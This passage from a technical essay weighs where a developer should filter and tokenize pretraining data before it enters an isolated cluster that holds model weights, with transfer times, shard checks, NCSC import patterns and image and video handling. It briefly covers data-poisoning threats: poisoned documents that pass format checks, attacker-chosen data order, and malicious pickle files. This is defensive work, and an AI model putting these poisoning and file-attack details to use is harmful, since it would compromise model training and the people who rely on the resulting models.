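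The middle arrangement seems best for a developer with a recipe worth keeping secret. It moves three times as much data as the first, but this adds only nine hours. The main drawback is the extra screening, which costs about $300,000 more in chip time and takes 700 more person-weeks of review. Much of the extra text will fail the stricter filters inside the isolated environment, so reviewers will spend time on documents that are never used for training.

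A developer can reduce the amount of screening by also removing near-copies outside the isolated environment. The method is public, and the count attached to each document preserves most of the useful information in the copies. If deduplication removes 23% of documents, as it did for Olmo 3, the developer has 20 billion to screen instead of 26 billion.

Doing everything outside suits a developer that uses mostly published methods, or one that can't find enough reviewers.

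Bringing the raw crawl inside is hard to justify for text. It makes changing the extractor easier, but a developer can run the new extractor outside and send in the results in less than a day, plus the time to screen them. The exception would be a developer whose extractor is a protected model, such as one that reads pages as images.

Images and video shrink much less in preparation, so the second and third arrangements differ less, and the main way to save time is to discard unwanted items outside the isolated environment. Each 10% filtered out of the 3 PB multimodal set means 300 TB less to transfer, which saves four days on a 10 Gb/s link.

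## Where to tokenize

Tokenization takes little compute and barely changes how much data crosses the isolation boundary, so where to do it depends mainly on which software the developer is willing to run inside. Sending tokens leaves that software very little to check, while sending plain text leaves the developer more options but takes about six hours longer for 40 trillion tokens on a 10 Gb/s link.

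### From a sentence to integers

A tokenizer uses a fixed pattern to split text into short pieces, roughly one word each. It then breaks each piece into bytes and repeats the merges that built the vocabulary, in the same order.

The public tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) shows how this works. The 256 possible bytes have the numbers 0 to 255, and each merge takes the next free number. The first merge joined a space and "t" (256), the third joined "h" and "e" (258), and the seventh joined those two results into " the" (262). To encode " the", the tokenizer starts with four bytes, applies the same three merges, and produces the single integer 262.

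Here is a whole sentence. Each word after the first includes the space before it.

```
The   quick   brown   fox     jumps   over   the   lazy    dog    .
464   2068    7586    21831   18045   625    262   16931   3290   13
```

The sentence has 44 bytes and becomes ten tokens, or 4.4 bytes per token, close to Olmo 3's average of 4.5. "The" and " the" have different token IDs because their bytes differ.

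*K2-V2* describes special tokens, which don't stand for any text. Some are for code with a missing middle section and for whole code repositories, and the K2 Team later added others for reasoning and tool use.

### How shards store tokens

Most programs put an end-of-text token after each document in a tokenized shard to show the model where one document ends and the next begins. With that token, the example has 11 integers. At four bytes each, they take up 44 bytes, the same as the original sentence.

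In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens stored this way. Their software joined the documents and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so a document could start in one sequence and finish in another. It then fed the sequences to the model in a fixed random order. To study memorization, the team later edited the tokenized files directly, inserting extra passages between documents in 818,000 sequences. Staff inside an isolated environment could use similar tools to delete a document without going back to the text.

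Many training programs also keep an index file that records where each document starts. At eight bytes per position, the index for Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take up 78 GB.

### Tokens compared with compressed text

The table shows Olmo 3's 8.14 trillion tokens of web text in five forms, with transfer times for a 10 Gb/s link at 70% of its line rate.

| Form | Bytes per token | Size | Transfer time |
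|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.5 | 36.5 TB | 11.6 hours |
| Tokens, 4 bytes each | 4 | 33 TB | 10.3 hours |
| Tokens, 3 bytes each | 3 | 24 TB | 7.8 hours |
| Tokens, packed at 17 bits each | 2.1 | 17 TB | 5.5 hours |
| Compressed text | about 1.7 | about 14 TB | 4.4 hours |

A token ID fits in seventeen bits if the vocabulary has at most 131,072 tokens. Wei and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000, so each ID fits in two bytes, but a smaller vocabulary usually splits the same text into more tokens.

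The figure for compressed text seems reasonable, though it comes from HPLT 3.0, whose files include metadata and many languages, so English alone could differ. The first gigabyte of English Wikipedia, a standard test file, compresses to about 32% of its original size with the common compressor gzip and about 22% with the newer Zstandard at its strongest setting. Those ratios would reduce Olmo 3's text to 12 TB or 8 TB. Ordinary web text probably compresses less well, because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup.

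A developer can also compress tokens by giving frequent ones shorter codes, which would probably reduce the average to around 11 bits per token, or 11 TB in total. But tokens and text hold the same information, so a perfect compressor would shrink both to the same size.

Compression also adds a security risk, because a decompressor inside the environment has to process data that an attacker may have written. Sending 40 trillion tokens would take 0.9 days as compressed text and 2.4 days as plain text. Since screening takes weeks, saving a day and a half seems a poor reason to add a decompressor.

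### A format with almost nothing to parse

The best reason to tokenize outside is that software inside can then check a shard with simple arithmetic, without a parser for HTML, PDFs or archives. It confirms that the file's length matches the manifest and is a multiple of four, and that every integer is smaller than the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, only one in 32,768 possible four-byte values is valid, so the checks almost always catch random damage.

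It should also reject special tokens that don't belong in pretraining data. A web page can contain the text of a special token, and a misconfigured tokenizer will convert that text into the real token. Checking the output against a list of permitted special tokens, perhaps only the end-of-text token, catches this.

These protections require the shard to be a bare array. Python programs often save data in the pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so an attacker can use a pickle file to take over the computer that opens it.

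The index needs checking as well. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, which draws lessons from a program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, Bratus warns against treating metadata as harmless, because some software will eventually act on it. If the index lists a document as 5,000 tokens long but the file has only 3,000 left, software that doesn't check the length may read or overwrite unrelated memory. Software inside the isolated environment should confirm that the positions in the index start at zero, always increase and never go past the end of the file.

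Bratus also advises rejecting bad input instead of repairing it, since attackers can exploit the repairs. The receiver should therefore reject an entire shard if it contains one invalid integer. The receiver should also verify the signature on the manifest's raw bytes before parsing its entries, because parser bugs can let an attacker in before any signature check.

### The NCSC's import pattern

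The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed a similar approach for bringing files into sensitive government networks. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure for file-cleaning software, lists three parts of the NCSC's pattern for safely importing data:

- convert complex files to a simple format that a machine can verify
- check the structure and values of the simple files
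- prevent active code, such as macros, from running on the destination system

Conversion happens before the crossing and verification after it. Both are necessary, because an attacker who controls the converting computer can make it send anything. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a product that verifies the data on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the manufacturer configures for one job, so ordinary software bugs can't undermine the check.

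Token shards suit this design better than office documents. Software on the far side has to rebuild a Word file after it crosses as simple data, but a model reads the integers as they are. A hardware check would also be simple. At 100 Gb/s, 3.1 billion four-byte integers arrive per second, so a chip that checks 16 at a time must run at about 195 MHz, well within the range of current FPGAs.

NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* does not count a diode followed by software parsers on the trusted side as a cross-domain design, the agency's term for a controlled flow between networks with different levels of trust. It says untrusted content should at least pass a structural check in hardware. The same document calls diodes useful for bringing hard-to-inspect data, such as network captures, into isolated monitoring systems. A raw crawl is similarly hard to inspect,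 but a monitoring system is a less valuable target than a cluster that holds model weights.

The NCSC is phasing out this pattern. It published new guidance in May 2026, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import and export ones. The new guidance describes a sequence of steps that build confidence in data as it moves between zones. A developer planning a cluster now should follow that guidance, though it still makes sense to convert data to a simple format and then verify it.

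### What a format check can't find

These checks protect only against malformed files. A poisoned document passes them because it tokenizes to valid integers. The NCSC's pattern includes "semantic" verification, but that only checks whether values make sense for the program that will use them. It can't show whether a paragraph teaches a model something dangerous.

A range check also cannot detect the wrong tokenizer, because shards made with a different vocabulary of similar size pass every test but decode to nonsense. Small differences between tokenizers are harder to notice. According to Atsentia's *Mojo-tokenizer*, skipping the initial splitting step produces valid tokens that don't match the standard output. The manifest should therefore include a hash of the tokenizer's files, and staff inside the environment should decode and read a sample of each delivery.

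Screening for poison has to work on text, so if tokenization is the last step before the corpus enters the isolated environment, the screening software has to decode the shards first. Decoding only requires looking up each token ID in a table, and Atsentia reports a speed of 144 million tokens per second on Apple hardware. At that speed, decoding 40 trillion tokens takes a little over three days on one machine, or a few hours on twenty.

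### Why staff inside may want text

Developers sometimes change tokenizers. Adding special tokens, as the K2 Team did, does not change existing token IDs, but changing the merges can alter every tokenized shard.

Wei and colleagues based their models on Llama 3 but replaced its 128,000-token vocabulary with one of 50,000 to save parameters. A model stores a vector for each token in an input table and another in an output table. With 2,048 numbers per vector, the two tables need 524 million parameters for 128,000 tokens and 205 million for 50,000. The difference is large for a model with a billion parameters but negligible for one with a trillion. A team that runs small experiments before a large training run may therefore want the same text tokenized with two vocabularies.

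Filters and rewriting models also need text. Staff can recover it from tokens only if they have the exact tokenizer and it discarded nothing. A byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's can reproduce every byte. Others first normalize the text, which can turn "x²" into "x2" and ruin a formula. Some tokenizers also reduce repeated spaces to one, which can break Python code. Before sending the shards, staff in the staging area can check for such losses by decoding each document and comparing its hash with the original's.

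A tokenized corpus also lacks each document's web address, date and quality scores unless the developer sends them separately. At 100 bytes per document, this metadata would add about 1 TB for Olmo 3's web text. End-of-text tokens preserve the boundaries between documents, but staff will have trouble regrouping the documents by source if they have already been shuffled and cut into sequences.

Tokenizing outside can also reveal part of a secret recipe. Tokenizer training merges the most frequent pairs first, so the merge order gives clues about the languages and the amount of code in the sample used to build the vocabulary. The K2 Team weighted its sample to encode English and Arabic efficiently, and the resulting vocabulary would probably make that obvious. This matters less if the developer plans to publish the tokenizer anyway, as OpenAI has done for several models.

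The order of the training data is also worth protecting because it may affect whether a model forgets poisoned data. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget sensitive passages that appear only early in training. If models forget poisoned data in the same way, an attacker who could choose the order would put it near the end. A developer can prevent this by shuffling the data inside the isolated environment, with a random seed generated there.

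### Sending text and tokenizing inside

A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by sending plain text in a format nearly as simple as a token shard. One file contains the documents, end to end, in UTF-8. A second contains each document's end position, as an array of eight-byte integers. Software inside the isolated environment checks the positions, confirms that the text is valid UTF-8, and rejects control characters other than tabs and line breaks. This follows the NCSC's advice to allow only known-good data. Metadata can be sent in similar files with fixed fields.

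Staff then run the tokenizer inside, where it processes text from strangers. The tokenizer is much simpler than an HTML or PDF parser, but unusual text can still cause trouble. Some tokenizers become very slow on long strings without spaces, so the format should limit their length.

Tokenizing takes little computing power with the right software. At 4.5 bytes per token, 180 TB of text yields 40 trillion tokens. The table uses published speeds for four tokenizers. *Quicktok* gives its developer's measurement, and gmagazine reports the other three speeds from a test on one server. Gigatoken is a new program by Marcel Rød, a doctoral student at Stanford.

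| Tokenizer | Processor cores | Speed | Time for 180 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokenizers | 144 | 24.8 MB/s | 84 days |
| tiktoken (OpenAI) | 144 | 36.0 MB/s | 58 days |
| Quicktok | 8 | 706 MB/s | 3 days |
| Gigatoken | 144 | 24.5 GB/s | 2 hours |

The first two results are slow mostly because the programs make poor use of so many cores. Atsentia measured tiktoken at 5.1 million tokens per second, or about 23 MB/s, apparently on a single core. If each of 144 cores ran its own copy at that speed, the job would take about 15 hours. Quicktok reaches 88 MB/s per core, and Gigatoken reaches 170 MB/s.

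Gigatoken's figure may not hold for other workloads. Bhabra's *Gigatoken* tested the claimed thousandfold speedup and found one of 30 to 40 times. At 40 times tiktoken's speed in the table, one server would still finish 180 TB in about a day and a half. The developer should also compare any fast tokenizer's output with the original's before using it.

The draft SL5 Standard's two boundaries make this arrangement more attractive. Text can cross the outer boundary into the general internal network, where staff filter, mix and tokenize it. Only arrays of integers then cross the inner boundary into the Weight Enclave, so the machines that hold the weights never read text. This seems the best choice for a developer that wants to keep adjusting its data. A developer that has settled its mix and streams shards in during training has less use for text inside and can tokenize outside.

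### Images and video

Images have no simple format that is equally compact. An image file can also hide other content, and some files, called polyglots, are valid in two formats at once. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a tool that opens an image and writes the picture to a new file without metadata. This removes anything hidden before or after the picture or in its comments. A developer can do this outside the isolated environment, but the result is still a JPEG or similar file that needs a decoder inside.

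Sending raw pixels would avoid the decoder but make the images about 15 times larger. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 3 MB at three bytes per pixel, compared with the 200 KB assumed for a JPEG. The 5 billion images in the multimodal set would grow from 1 PB to 15 PB, and sending them over a 10 Gb/s link would take 198 days instead of 13. Shrinking every image to 448 by 448 pixels first would reduce that to 3 PB and 40 days, but the team couldn't train on the full-size versions without another delivery. Most developers would probably do better to save every image in one format outside the environment, then decode the images inside it on machines that have no access to the weights.

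Video decoders are even more complicated. A developer can avoid running them inside the isolated environment by extracting one 50 KB frame per second of video before the transfer. For the multimodal set, this replaces 1.8 PB of video with 360 TB of images and cuts the transfer from 24 days to about five. The developer then has to transfer the soundtrack as a separate audio file.
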